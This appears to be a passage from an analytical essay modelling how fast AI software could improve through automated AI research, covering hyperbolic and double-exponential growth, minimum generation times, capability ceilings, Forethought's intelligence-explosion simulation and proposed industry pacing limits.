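AI companies began discussing such limits publicly in late 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI labs would agree on the limits and that each step up would require safeguards. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes a statement in which Altman said the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human capabilities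 grew.

Limits of this kind would make software improve in bursts separated by pauses, and the average pace would depend on how long each pause lasted. Suppose each limit is four times the last, the safeguards for each step take six months, and r is 1.5, with software initially doubling once a month. Software then takes 1.6 months of growth to reach the first limit, 1 month to reach the second and about 0.6 months to reach the third, plus the six-month pause each time. The periods of growth soon become negligible next to the pauses, so software improves fourfold about every six months, which is exponential growth on average even though r is far from 1.

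The proposal depends on the pauses not getting shorter. If AI also sped up the work on safeguards, or companies became quicker to declare them adequate, the stepwise growth could become as fast as the growth it was meant to replace. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Enforcing a limit also requires a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Labs would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but points out that this one ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which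 models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. That stage can greatly increase how much research an AI does on a given chip. S could therefore keep growing under a limit on loss alone, and such a limit would encourage companies to seek progress that the measure doesn't capture.

Anthropic chose to slow the self-improvement loop itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development, and Landymore reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among the principles Amodei proposes for legislation.

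If each new model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds of improvement a year. If every round improved software by the same factor, growth could be no faster than exponential. But the wait does not limit how much a model improves on its predecessor. If each round doubled software quality, software could still become 67 million times better in a year, and if the gains increased from round to round, growth would be faster than exponential. Two weeks is a short delay at the pace of software progress in 2026, and it would start to matter only if the rest of the loop took weeks instead of months.

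## Checking whether a predicted infinity survives a change of model

Every blow-up date so far depends on two simplifying assumptions: the growth rate of software is a power of the software level, and each improvement feeds back into research instantly. But progress need not follow a power law, and AI companies improve their models in rounds. Ord drops the two assumptions one after the other and finds that growth usually still accelerates but often no longer reaches infinity in finite time.

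### Replacing the power law

Let the speed of progress depend on the software level in any way at all:

dS/dt = f(S)

While S rises by a small amount dS, the time that passes is dS/f(S), just as the time needed for a short stretch of road is its length divided by the speed. Adding up these times from the starting level S0 to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dS/f(S), taken from S0 to ∞

Software becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if f(S) is positive at every level from S0 upwards and this integral is finite. If f(S) fell to zero at some level, S would stop rising there. If the integral were infinite, S would grow without limit but stay finite at every date. For the power law, f(S) is k × S^(1 + s), and the integral equals 1/(s × g0) whenever s is above zero, the same blow-up time as before.

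Other functions can behave differently:

- With f(S) = S², the integral is 1/S0, so S blows up.
- With f(S) = S × ln S, the time needed to reach level S is ln(ln S) − ln(ln S0). This rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so S never becomes infinite.
- With f(S) = S × (ln S)², the time needed is 1/ln S0 − 1/ln S. It can't exceed 1/ln S0, so S blows up again.

The case without a blow-up is easy to solve. The growth rate of S is the speed at which ln S rises, so the equation makes ln S grow in proportion to itself. S therefore grows double-exponentially:

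S(t) = S0^(e^t)

Its growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. The next table compares four paths that all start at S = 2 with one doubling a month. (A start at S = 1 would fail for the two functions that contain a logarithm, because ln 1 is zero and software would never improve.)

| f(S) is proportional to | Time to reach 2^10 | Time to reach 2^100 | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
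| S | 9 months | 99 months | never |
| S × ln S | 2.3 months | 4.6 months | never |
| S × (ln S)² | 0.9 months | 0.99 months | 1 month |
| S² | 1.44 months | 1.44 months | 1.44 months |

With S × (ln S)², successive doublings take 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20 of a month, and the infinite series adds up to exactly one month. With S × ln S, they take about 21, 12, 9 and 7 days. These durations also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum has no limit.

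Ord suggests that the logarithm might arise because AI researchers learn a little from each other's work. If each of S researchers contributes in proportion to ln S, their combined output is proportional to S × ln S. Ord later discovered that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same equation in 2003, partly because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Under this equation, the growth rate eventually falls if ideas get even slightly harder to find. For example, with a very mild difficulty exponent that makes the growth rate proportional to ln S × S^(−0.05), the rate rises until S is about 2^29 and then falls permanently.

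Cunningham and colleagues allow for this case in their definitions. They call acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate is higher at higher levels of technology while all outside inputs stay fixed, and they reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Under a power law, self-sustaining acceleration always leads to an explosion, but with S × ln S it doesn't. The acceleration exponent s, measured at a given level, is then 1/ln S, which is 1.44 at S = 2, 0.14 at 2^10 and 0.014 at 2^100. It stays above zero, so growth always accelerates, but it falls too fast for an explosion.

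Because the integral runs to infinity, the answer can depend on levels that no software will reach. In an earlier example, s was 0.5, growth started at 0.2 per month and S became infinite after 10 months. Suppose instead that S follows the same path until software is a trillion times better, then grows exponentially at the rate it has reached. S then never becomes infinite, even though its path is the same as in the earlier example until 26 seconds before the blow-up.

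### Two types of growth explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) distinguish two types of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which predates most of the current work on automated AI research. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines produce all goods and technology improves at a steady rate. Each machine produces more as technology improves, so reinvesting a fixed share of output adds more to the growth rate each year. If technology improves by 2% a year, the part of the growth rate that comes from investment keeps doubling every 35 years.

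For Type II, machines do all the research as well. The stock of ideas, A, then grows by K × A^φ a year, where K is the stock of machines and φ (phi) is above zero. Ideas end up growing faster than machines in this model, and the product of the two growth rates is proportional to A^φ. The growth rate of ideas must therefore rise at least as fast as the square root of A^φ, which is a positive power of A. The integral is therefore finite, and A reaches infinity in finite time.

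In the notation for software, φ is 1 − β, so the explosion requires β below 1. Jones later estimated β at about 3 for the American economy, which would rule out the explosion. Aghion and colleagues point to evidence that innovation is getting harder, but they add that an AI might take in far more existing knowledge than any person can.

Whether their model reaches infinity also depends on how well machines can replace people. If the production functions are power laws, a Type II explosion can occur even though people still do some of the tasks. Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credits Trammell with a correct proof, so the result stands. But if tasks are harder to substitute for one another than a power law implies, the tasks left to people keep growth rates from exploding.

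Hyperbolic growth in software is Type II. The double-exponential path from S × ln S is Type I, and so is growth at r = 1 when the stock of chips grows exponentially. Ord gives a simpler example of Type I, in which software grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, growth accelerates forever, but S is finite at every date. People who predict a "singularity" differ on which type they mean. Aghion and colleagues read the writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II and Kurzweil, who gives a date of 2045, as expecting Type I.

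### Improvement in rounds

Replacing continuous time makes a bigger difference than replacing the power law. A new model has to be designed, trained, tested and deployed before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Because the feedback equation uses continuous time, its generation time is zero.

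Suppose the generation time is one month and each round adds S² to the software level S. Starting from 1, S rises over six months to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10^13. The number of digits roughly doubles each month, so growth is double-exponential. The continuous equation dS/dt = S², also starting from 1, reaches infinity after one month, when the stepwise model has only reached 2.

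A loop with a fixed generation time reaches only a finite level by any given date, however large the gains per round. It has completed a finite number of rounds by then, and each round adds a finite amount to a finite level. The same argument applies if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

An infinity is possible if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. By Ord's theorem, S becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains sum to infinity.

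The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so S is finite at that date. If the gains have a finite sum, S can never exceed its starting level plus that sum. If the times have a finite sum and the gains an infinite one, all the rounds finish by a fixed date, and by then S has passed every finite level.

Neither condition can make up for the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops, shown here with specific numbers. In one loop, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month and so on, and each round multiplies S by 2^S. The times have no finite sum, so S never becomes infinite. In the other loop, the n-th round lasts 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to S. These times add up to about 101 months, and S becomes infinite at the end of them.

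If both loops start from S = 1, then after a little over two months S has 620 digits in the loop without an infinity and is 3 in the loop with one. The second loop blows up more than eight years after the start, and an hour before that its S is still only about 1,100. A forecaster who considered only whether the model contains an infinity would therefore worry about the wrong loop.

A falling doubling time isn't enough to make software infinite at a finite date if the generation time stays fixed. In the loop that adds S² to S every month, software doubles about 22 times in the sixth month and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but S is finite at every date.

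The blow-up at month 8 in the paper-writing example does not depend on continuous time, because the rounds keep getting shorter. But by the sixteenth doubling, a round takes less than a day. If an AI needs a month to write a paper from start to finish, no round can be shorter than a month, however many AIs share the work, and the model no longer predicts an infinity.

### Solomonoff's example with a minimum generation time

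Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's chip model meets both conditions of the theorem. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, which add up to 4 years. The gains have no limit, so chip speed becomes infinite at year 4.

The original model has no separate rounds. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a constant yearly budget for buying AI researchers, whose cost falls faster as the research community grows. Let c be the size of that community, human and artificial, with the human part counted as 1. His equations combine into

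dc/dt = 0.087 × (c² − 1) + R

where R measures the budget. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. The right-hand side equals R at the start and later grows like c², so by the integral test any positive budget leads to infinity. The budget only affects the date, which is less than 5 years away if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1 and a little over 21 years if R is 0.01.

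Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even that prediction depends on the steep end of the curve. In his equations, the community reaches a hundred times its human size only about six weeks before the blow-up, and new chips usually take far longer than that to manufacture.

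Setting a minimum time for each round removes the infinity from Ord's version. The next table assumes that each round still doubles chip speed and that rounds get shorter until they reach that minimum.

| Shortest possible round | Chip speed after 3.75 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 16 times the start | infinite | – |
| 1 day | 16 times | 2,048 times | 10^113 times |
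| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 32 times | 512 times |

The four paths are identical for 3.75 years. After that, the paths with a minimum become exponential, at a rate that depends entirely on the minimum. With three-month rounds, chips are still improving 16-fold a year, much faster than at the start. (The figure for one-day rounds is far beyond anything physics would allow, so a limit on chip speed would end that path.)

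Ord expects something similar in AI. The loops that could contribute to self-improvement differ enormously in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, designing a better initial training method takes months, and an agent can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord thinks they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI speeds up the loops from human to machine pace, and then settle into a much faster exponential until it nears a ceiling.

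As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, growth settles into an exponential only if the percentage gain per round doesn't keep rising.

### The reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev's reproduction number helps to separate the threshold from the infinity, because his model includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on research. The number is

R_AI = χ × a/σ

Here, a measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research if nothing is lost along the way. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after losses in testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. In the feedback equation, χ × a corresponds to the labour exponent p and σ to the difficulty exponent β, so R_AI = 1 is the same threshold as r = 1.

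A loop can cross the threshold because the fraction χ rises, even if the AI gets no more intelligent. If a is 1.5 and σ is 1, a company that uses 60% of the potential gain has a reproduction number of 0.9. If it tests and adopts AI-written improvements more efficiently and raises that share to 80%, the number rises to 1.2. People can still do much of the work in such a company. A fully autonomous process could have a lower χ if many of its results failed their tests.

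The delay doesn't affect the threshold, because at a reproduction number of exactly 1 a small lead stays the same size, and a constant lead is the same before and after any delay. But Burtsev shows that above the threshold, the growth rate of a lead, measured in doublings of software, can't exceed ln(R_AI) divided by the delay, however much computing power goes into research. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead takes at least ten months to double.

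The same delay removes the infinity from the feedback equation. If research at time t relies on AI labour from the software of d months earlier, while its difficulty depends on the current level, the equation becomes

(dS/dt)/S = k × S(t − d)^p × S(t)^(−β)

Over any stretch of d months, labour depends on software levels reached before the stretch began. Those levels are finite, so S stays finite throughout the stretch, and the same argument applies to each later one. When r is above 1, the number of doublings achieved so far is eventually multiplied by about r every d months. With r = 1.5 and a delay of three months, 100 doublings would become roughly 150 after three months and 225 after six. The delay therefore turns the Type II explosion into a Type I explosion, but growth still accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

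The reproduction number R_AI describes the loop at one moment and can change as software improves, whereas the feedback equation keeps r constant. Burtsev also applies R_AI to several companies that learn from one another. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads in the next round to a gain 0.8 times as large at the same company and one 0.3 times as large at the other. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but if both start with equal gains, each company's next gain is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 times as large. An estimate of r from one company's internal data could therefore miss a feedback loop that spans the industry.

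Burtsev's simulations show how much feedback can speed up progress without any infinity. They assume a six-month delay and a fixed ceiling on capability, with general human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80% of the way. Going from the first level to the second takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with feedback that never crosses the threshold, and less than half a year with the strongest feedback. Nobody has measured the strength of feedback directly, so the values used are illustrative and the intervals aren't forecasts.

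### When the continuous equation is still a good approximation

The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, which is nearly accurate when rounds are short. If each round improves software by 5%, the equation gives 5.1%, and the difference hardly matters. But if each round doubles software, the equation multiplies it by 2.7 instead of 2, and the error compounds. So the equation is a reasonable guide as long as the generation time is well below the doubling time.

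This can hold over a large range. With r = 1.5 and p = 1, if software initially doubles once a month, the blow-up comes after 4.3 months. If a round takes three days, the doubling time falls to the length of a round after about 3.9 months, when software is around a thousand times better. The continuous equation is fairly accurate for most of that improvement. If a round takes half a month, the equation is fairly accurate for only about the first two months, during which software improves eightfold. If a round takes several months, as it does when each round requires training a large model from scratch, the equation is wrong from the start.

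Rounds might also get shorter as software improves. Eth and Davidson consider AI systems that train their successors faster, which would repeatedly reduce the generation time, though they don't suggest that this could go on indefinitely. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the question in more detail and tentatively concludes that retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it.

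On fixed chips, halving the length of a training run without making the model worse takes one doubling of training efficiency. Suppose that without retraining the growth rate would double after every five doublings of software, so that s is 0.2. If training runs must halve in length each time the growth rate doubles, one extra doubling of software goes into shortening them, and the growth rate doubles after every six. In general, s falls to s/(1 + s), which is still positive, so the model still predicts a blow-up. For the same initial growth rate, the blow-up comes later by only 1.44 times the initial doubling time. With r = 1.5 and an initial doubling time of one month, it moves from 4.3 months to 5.8.

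The delay is longer if training runs are still slow when AI takes over the research. In Forethought's spreadsheet model, retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except with very extreme inputs, the explosion takes more than ten months in the 100-day case and more than seven in the 30-day case. The simple analysis gives a smaller slowdown because it assumes companies have been shortening their training runs for some time, so the runs are already very short when the spreadsheet begins.

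The simple analysis predicts that the software level becomes infinite at a finite date only because it assumes training runs can become arbitrarily short. The steps of a training run must happen in sequence, so some minimum length seems very likely, and with any minimum the software level can't become infinite by a finite date. Acceleration before runs reach the minimum is the same whether that minimum is a day or a month, but the software level at which acceleration stops depends on it. For this reason, Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

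## Adding a limit to how good software can become

A minimum generation time keeps software finite at every date, but it still lets S grow without end, which real software can't do. A chip performs a limited number of operations per second, so an infinite S would require AI systems that do research without computing anything. Forethought gives the example of a pocket calculator, which will never match a top human expert however good its program is. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. He compares hyperbolic growth to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process that later levels off in an S-shaped curve.

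Ord notes that some measures of capability could reach infinity without anything impossible happening. One is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on some kind of task, the mean time between failures would be infinite, although the success rate would only be 100%. S is different because it measures an amount of work.

### World population as a hyperbola that ended

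Human population is the best-known case of growth that stopped being hyperbolic. The curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted to it in 1960 reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that the curve arises because more people have more ideas, and better technology lets the land support more people. Ord notes that Kremer's equations produce hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity.

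The acceleration ended in the 1960s, when world population growth peaked at around 2% a year. It has since fallen below 1%. As incomes rose, families had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to proportionally more people. This broke the feedback loop even though the Earth could still feed many more people than it had.

Someone who watched only the total world population could have believed it was following a hyperbola for thirty years after the growth rate had stopped rising. A hyperbola that passes through 3 billion people in 1960 and becomes infinite in late 2026 reaches 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in 2010. The actual population was about 5.6 billion in 1993 and about 7 billion in 2010.

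### Kinds of ceiling

The effective limit is the highest software level attainable on given hardware. Ord describes several things that could set a ceiling for AI, at very different heights:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- The solar system has only one star to supply energy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
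- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a chip than some other kind of program would.
- Training data lacks a lot of human knowledge, especially knowledge that people don't put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have weaknesses that stop it well before any of these limits.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could end far below the limits of intelligence itself, though discussions often assume it would continue until it reached them. He also thinks two explosions could end at different levels.

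### Forethought's simulation

The most detailed attempt to add a limit on software improvement to the feedback equation is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Their simulation starts when AI takes over all the research at a company and holds the stock of chips fixed. The simulation has four inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
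|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort at the start, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the effective limit | 6 factors of ten | 11 factors of ten | 16 factors of ten |

The simulation then repeats three steps:

1. Before full automation, S doubles every three months. Dividing three months by the initial speed-up gives the length of the first doubling.
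2. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. This is the factor 2^(−s) from the equation without a limit.
3. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r is zero when software reaches the limit.

If software can double 40 times before reaching its limit and r starts at 2, r falls by 0.05 with each doubling. After 20 doublings, r drops below 1, and progress slows from then on.

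Forethought runs the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The distance to the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. The other three inputs follow a log-uniform distribution, in which a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. Under this distribution, r starts above 1 in 58% of the runs.

The evidence for these ranges varies a lot. The range for r starts from data on past research. For the initial speed-up, two surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model gave figures between 10 and 28. Forethought chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by the time AI does all the research. Forethought knows of no good evidence on how much parallel work is wasted, which is half of what determines p.

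### How Forethought estimated the limit

The estimate has two parts, both about learning efficiency. The first compares AI with people. The human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so thirty years of learning take about 10^24 operations. Forethought assumes developers will need about 10^28 operations to train the first AI that can automate research. That AI would be 4 factors of ten less efficient than a human learner, or between 2 and 6 after allowing for uncertainty.

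The second part asks how much better than a human a learner could be. Forethought lists possible gains and multiplies them:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
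| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between AI copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest gain comes from applying a rule for training language models that recommends about 20 pieces of data per adjustable number in the network. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, counting one per second. By this rule, it has far too little data for its size. Forethought admits that the rule may not apply to brains.

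Giving the learner only relevant data is one further gain, and multiplying all the listed gains together gives between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Forethought lowered the upper end to 10, partly because 14 seemed extremely high and partly because some gains might overlap. Including the gap between AI and people brings the range to between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

Much of this is guesswork. When Forethought published the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked why better learning algorithms should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics hardly restrict the number. Davidson agreed that this estimate was especially ungrounded. He had asked people with relevant knowledge how large each gain might be, then had others review the answers. He also said the true uncertainty was larger than the range in the simulation.

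Another reader multiplied the high-end estimates and got 14 factors of ten, not the 12 stated in the paper. Davidson corrected the error but kept the reduced figure of 10. He also reran the simulation with 16 instead of 10, which raised the chance of very large gains by about ten percentage points and barely changed the chance of moderate ones.

Past progress is little help in estimating the limit, which concerns how much more capability developers can get from the same computing power. Davidson knows of no data on that. Forethought cites an analysis in which the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 100 in three years, and the analysis found no much larger gains elsewhere. But that measures how much less computing power developers need to reproduce an old capability.

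### The median case by hand

This calculation uses the rules and median inputs from Forethought's paper but doesn't appear in it. r starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.033 per doubling, because eleven factors of ten are 36.5 doublings. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The second takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 0.966 times as long, or 11 days.

| Doublings completed | Days since the start | r | Length of the next doubling | Growth rate relative to the start |
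|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 1 |
| 3 | 33 | 1.10 | 10.4 days | 1.09 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.00 | 10.0 days | 1.14 |
| 12 | 126 | 0.81 | 11.2 days | 1.02 |
| 18 | 206 | 0.61 | 18 days | 0.62 |
| 24 | 378 | 0.41 | 58 days | 0.20 |
| 30 | 1,471 | 0.21 | 2.2 years | 0.01 |

r falls below 1 after about six doublings, when progress is only 14% faster than at the start. After another six doublings, progress is almost back to its starting speed. If r had stayed at 1.2, the level of software would have become infinite after 11 months. With the limit, it doubles nearly 24 times in the first year, compared with 32 times under steady exponential growth at the starting rate.

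Growth therefore does not necessarily accelerate much when r starts above 1. Most of the speed in this case comes from the eightfold jump when automation occurs, which would happen even if r were below 1.

### Starting with r = 2.4

If r starts twice as high, at 2.4, and the other inputs stay the same, r remains above 1 for 21 doublings. Progress peaks at 5.6 times its starting rate after about 104 days, when a doubling takes only two days. If r were fixed at 2.4, the model would reach infinity on day 100. With the limit, software on that day is about a million times better than at the start. It comes within a factor of about twelve of the limit on day 142 and then barely improves.

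A higher r helps twice, because each doubling speeds up progress more and r takes longer to fall to 1. If one treats growth as smooth, and D is the number of doublings to the limit, then for r above 1 progress peaks at

2^(p × D × (r − 1 − ln r)/r)

times its starting rate, where r is the starting value. (This gives 12% for the median case and 5.3 times for r = 2.4, slightly less than the step-by-step calculation.) Just above the threshold, r − 1 − ln r is close to (r − 1)²/2. Halving the distance between r and 1 therefore cuts the exponent to roughly a quarter, so an r only slightly above 1 achieves almost nothing before it drops below.

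The distance D is less certain than the calculation suggests, because the paper's units don't match. Forethought estimates the limit in training efficiency but runs the simulation in S, which it assumes has doubled about twice as often. It also describes the median limit as 11 years of AI progress at the recent pace, including progress from new chips. On its assumptions, software accounts for half of that progress, so a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings of S, and the limit would be 88 doublings away. A footnote in the paper uses four doublings a year, which puts the limit 44 doublings away and raises the peak in the median case from 14% to 16%.

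The next table compares the shortest and longest of these distances.

| Starting r | Doublings to the limit | r falls below 1 after | Peak growth rate relative to the start | Doublings in the first year | Equivalent in overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 36.5 | 6 doublings | 1.14 | 24 | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 88 | 15 doublings | 1.33 | 35 | 4.4 years |
| 2.4 | 36.5 | 21 doublings | 5.6 | 36 | 4.5 years |
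| 2.4 | 88 | 51 doublings | 58 | 82 | 10 years |

At r = 1.2, acceleration is weak with either distance to the limit. At r = 2.4, the peak differs tenfold between the two distances. The longer distance fits Forethought's published results better, because ten years of overall progress takes 80 doublings, more than a limit of 36.5 doublings would allow.

### How suddenly returns fall

The rule that r falls steadily from the first doubling is also a guess. Forethought says it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might fall much earlier if later improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

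Ord suggests a different way to build in a ceiling, borrowed from the logistic equation. If f(S) is the speed of progress without a limit, the speed with one is

dS/dt = f(S) − f(S)²/K

The second term hardly matters while f(S) is far below the constant K, and it stops growth completely when f(S) equals K.

The two rules give very different results for the same loop. Suppose p = 1, r = 2 and the ceiling is a million times the starting level. Under Forethought's rule, r falls to 1 halfway through the doublings, when software is at a thousand times its starting level, and progress peaks at about 10 times its starting rate. Under Ord's rule, progress keeps speeding up until software is 40% of the way to the ceiling, at 400,000 times its starting level, and peaks at about 470 times its starting rate. Knowing r and the height of the ceiling is therefore not enough to predict how fast progress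 would become.

Population growth is closer to Forethought's rule, since the feedback weakened long before people ran out of room. One case can't show that software will follow the same pattern, but Forethought researcher Davidson also leans toward that view. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson said there was a good chance that r would fall below 1 within 10 orders of magnitude, even if it started above 1.

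### Results and a more sceptical view

Forethought reports how many years of overall AI progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2024, software alone would squeeze into a shorter period.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT were three years apart, as were the first ChatGPT and o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. Three years of progress in one year would therefore be a large change, particularly for systems that already match human experts at AI research. Forethought doesn't expect thirty years of progress in one year, which would take either about 30 factors of ten of improvement or a completely new approach to AI.

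Fitting three years of progress into one requires little or no acceleration. If r were exactly 1 and the limit far away, any initial speed-up above six would be enough. The threshold is six rather than three because software has to make up for the missing progress from chips. Fitting ten years into one usually requires both a high r and a distant limit, so it is less likely, and the rerun with a higher limit mainly affected this case.

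The simulation leaves out AI systems that do part of the research before full automation. In a variant that includes them, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Forethought attributes the rise to the variant's inputs. The variant starts earlier, when less of the easy work has been done, so it uses a median r of 1.7 and puts the limit three factors of ten further away.

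Other forecasters have predicted both faster and more limited progress. The median forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is about six years of progress in eight months. Forethought's simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of something faster. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, also in 2025, doubted that a software explosion would continue beyond about a tenfold gain. A tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, which at the pace before automation is ten months of progress in S, or twenty months if the gain refers to training efficiency.

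The disagreement with Erdil and Barnett is partly about what counts as an explosion. In the median case with the shorter distance, acceleration lasts for six doublings, or just under 2 factors of ten, which isn't far from their figure. But software then improves by another 5 factors of ten within the year. Progress is slowing during this period, but it is still mostly faster than before automation. Someone worried about sudden changes in AI capability would care about those gains whether or not progress was still accelerating.

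### Ord's four phases

Forethought's simulation has a ceiling on software but no minimum generation time, so a doubling can be as short as the formula makes it. Ord combines the two limits and gets a sequence of four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. Growth accelerates as automation shortens the generation time.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
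4. The system approaches a ceiling, growth slows, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

As an invented example, suppose each round makes software twice as good, the first automated round takes six months, and each later round is 20% shorter than the one before. Without a minimum round length, the rounds add up to 30 months, after which software is infinitely good. If no round can take less than two weeks, the second phase ends after 12 rounds and 28 months, with software about 4,000 times better than when the phase began.

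If the ceiling is 11 factors of ten above the starting level and growth slows only in the last factor of ten, the third phase covers another 21 doublings in under ten months. More than half of the total improvement, counted in doublings, happens after acceleration has stopped. If each doubling took at least two months, the second phase would end after only five doublings, with software 32 times better than at the start, and the third would last almost five years.

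In this sequence, a hyperbola fits only the second phase. A company in the third phase would see a constant growth rate, as it did before automation, and couldn't tell from that rate how close the ceiling was. Ord doesn't estimate how long any phase would last, which depends on the shortest possible generation time and the height of the ceiling. Nobody has measured either.

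## Telling the three kinds of growth apart in data

A growth rate measured at one moment shows neither how far off a ceiling is nor whether r is above 1. A series of growth rates is more informative. If computing power is fixed and AI does all the research, 1/g changes at the constant rate −s, so plotting 1/g against time can separate the three kinds of growth.

### Plotting 1/g against time

For someone with a series of measurements of S, the procedure has three steps:

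1. Take the natural logarithm of each measurement.
2. Subtract each logarithm from the next one and divide by the time between them. The result is g for that interval.
3. Plot 1/g against time, placing each point at the middle of its interval.

The points fall along a straight line if r is above 1, stay level if r is 1, and rise along a straight line if r is below 1. The line's slope is −s, and a falling line reaches zero at the blow-up time.

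Suppose S is 1, 1.23, 1.56, 2.04 and 2.78 at monthly intervals. The growth rates are 0.21, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.31 per month, so 1/g is 4.7, 4.2, 3.7 and 3.2 months. Since 1/g falls by half a month every month, s is 0.5 and the blow-up comes ten months after the first measurement. Calculating r also requires the labour exponent p, because r = p/(p − s). With this slope, r is 2 if p is 1 and 6 if p is 0.6, but it is above 1 in both cases.

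Growth can accelerate without being hyperbolic, as in Ord's series of 10%, 20% and 30% growth in successive months. If that pattern continues, S grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Over the first five months, 1/g falls from 10 months to 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, along a curve that flattens out and never reaches zero.

Two points aren't enough to show the difference. A straight line through the first two values reaches zero in month 3, a line through months 9 and 10 reaches it in month 19, and a line through months 19 and 20 reaches it in month 39. If growth were truly hyperbolic, the predicted date of the blow-up would stay the same as new data came in. If the date keeps moving later, the forecaster is probably fitting the wrong curve.

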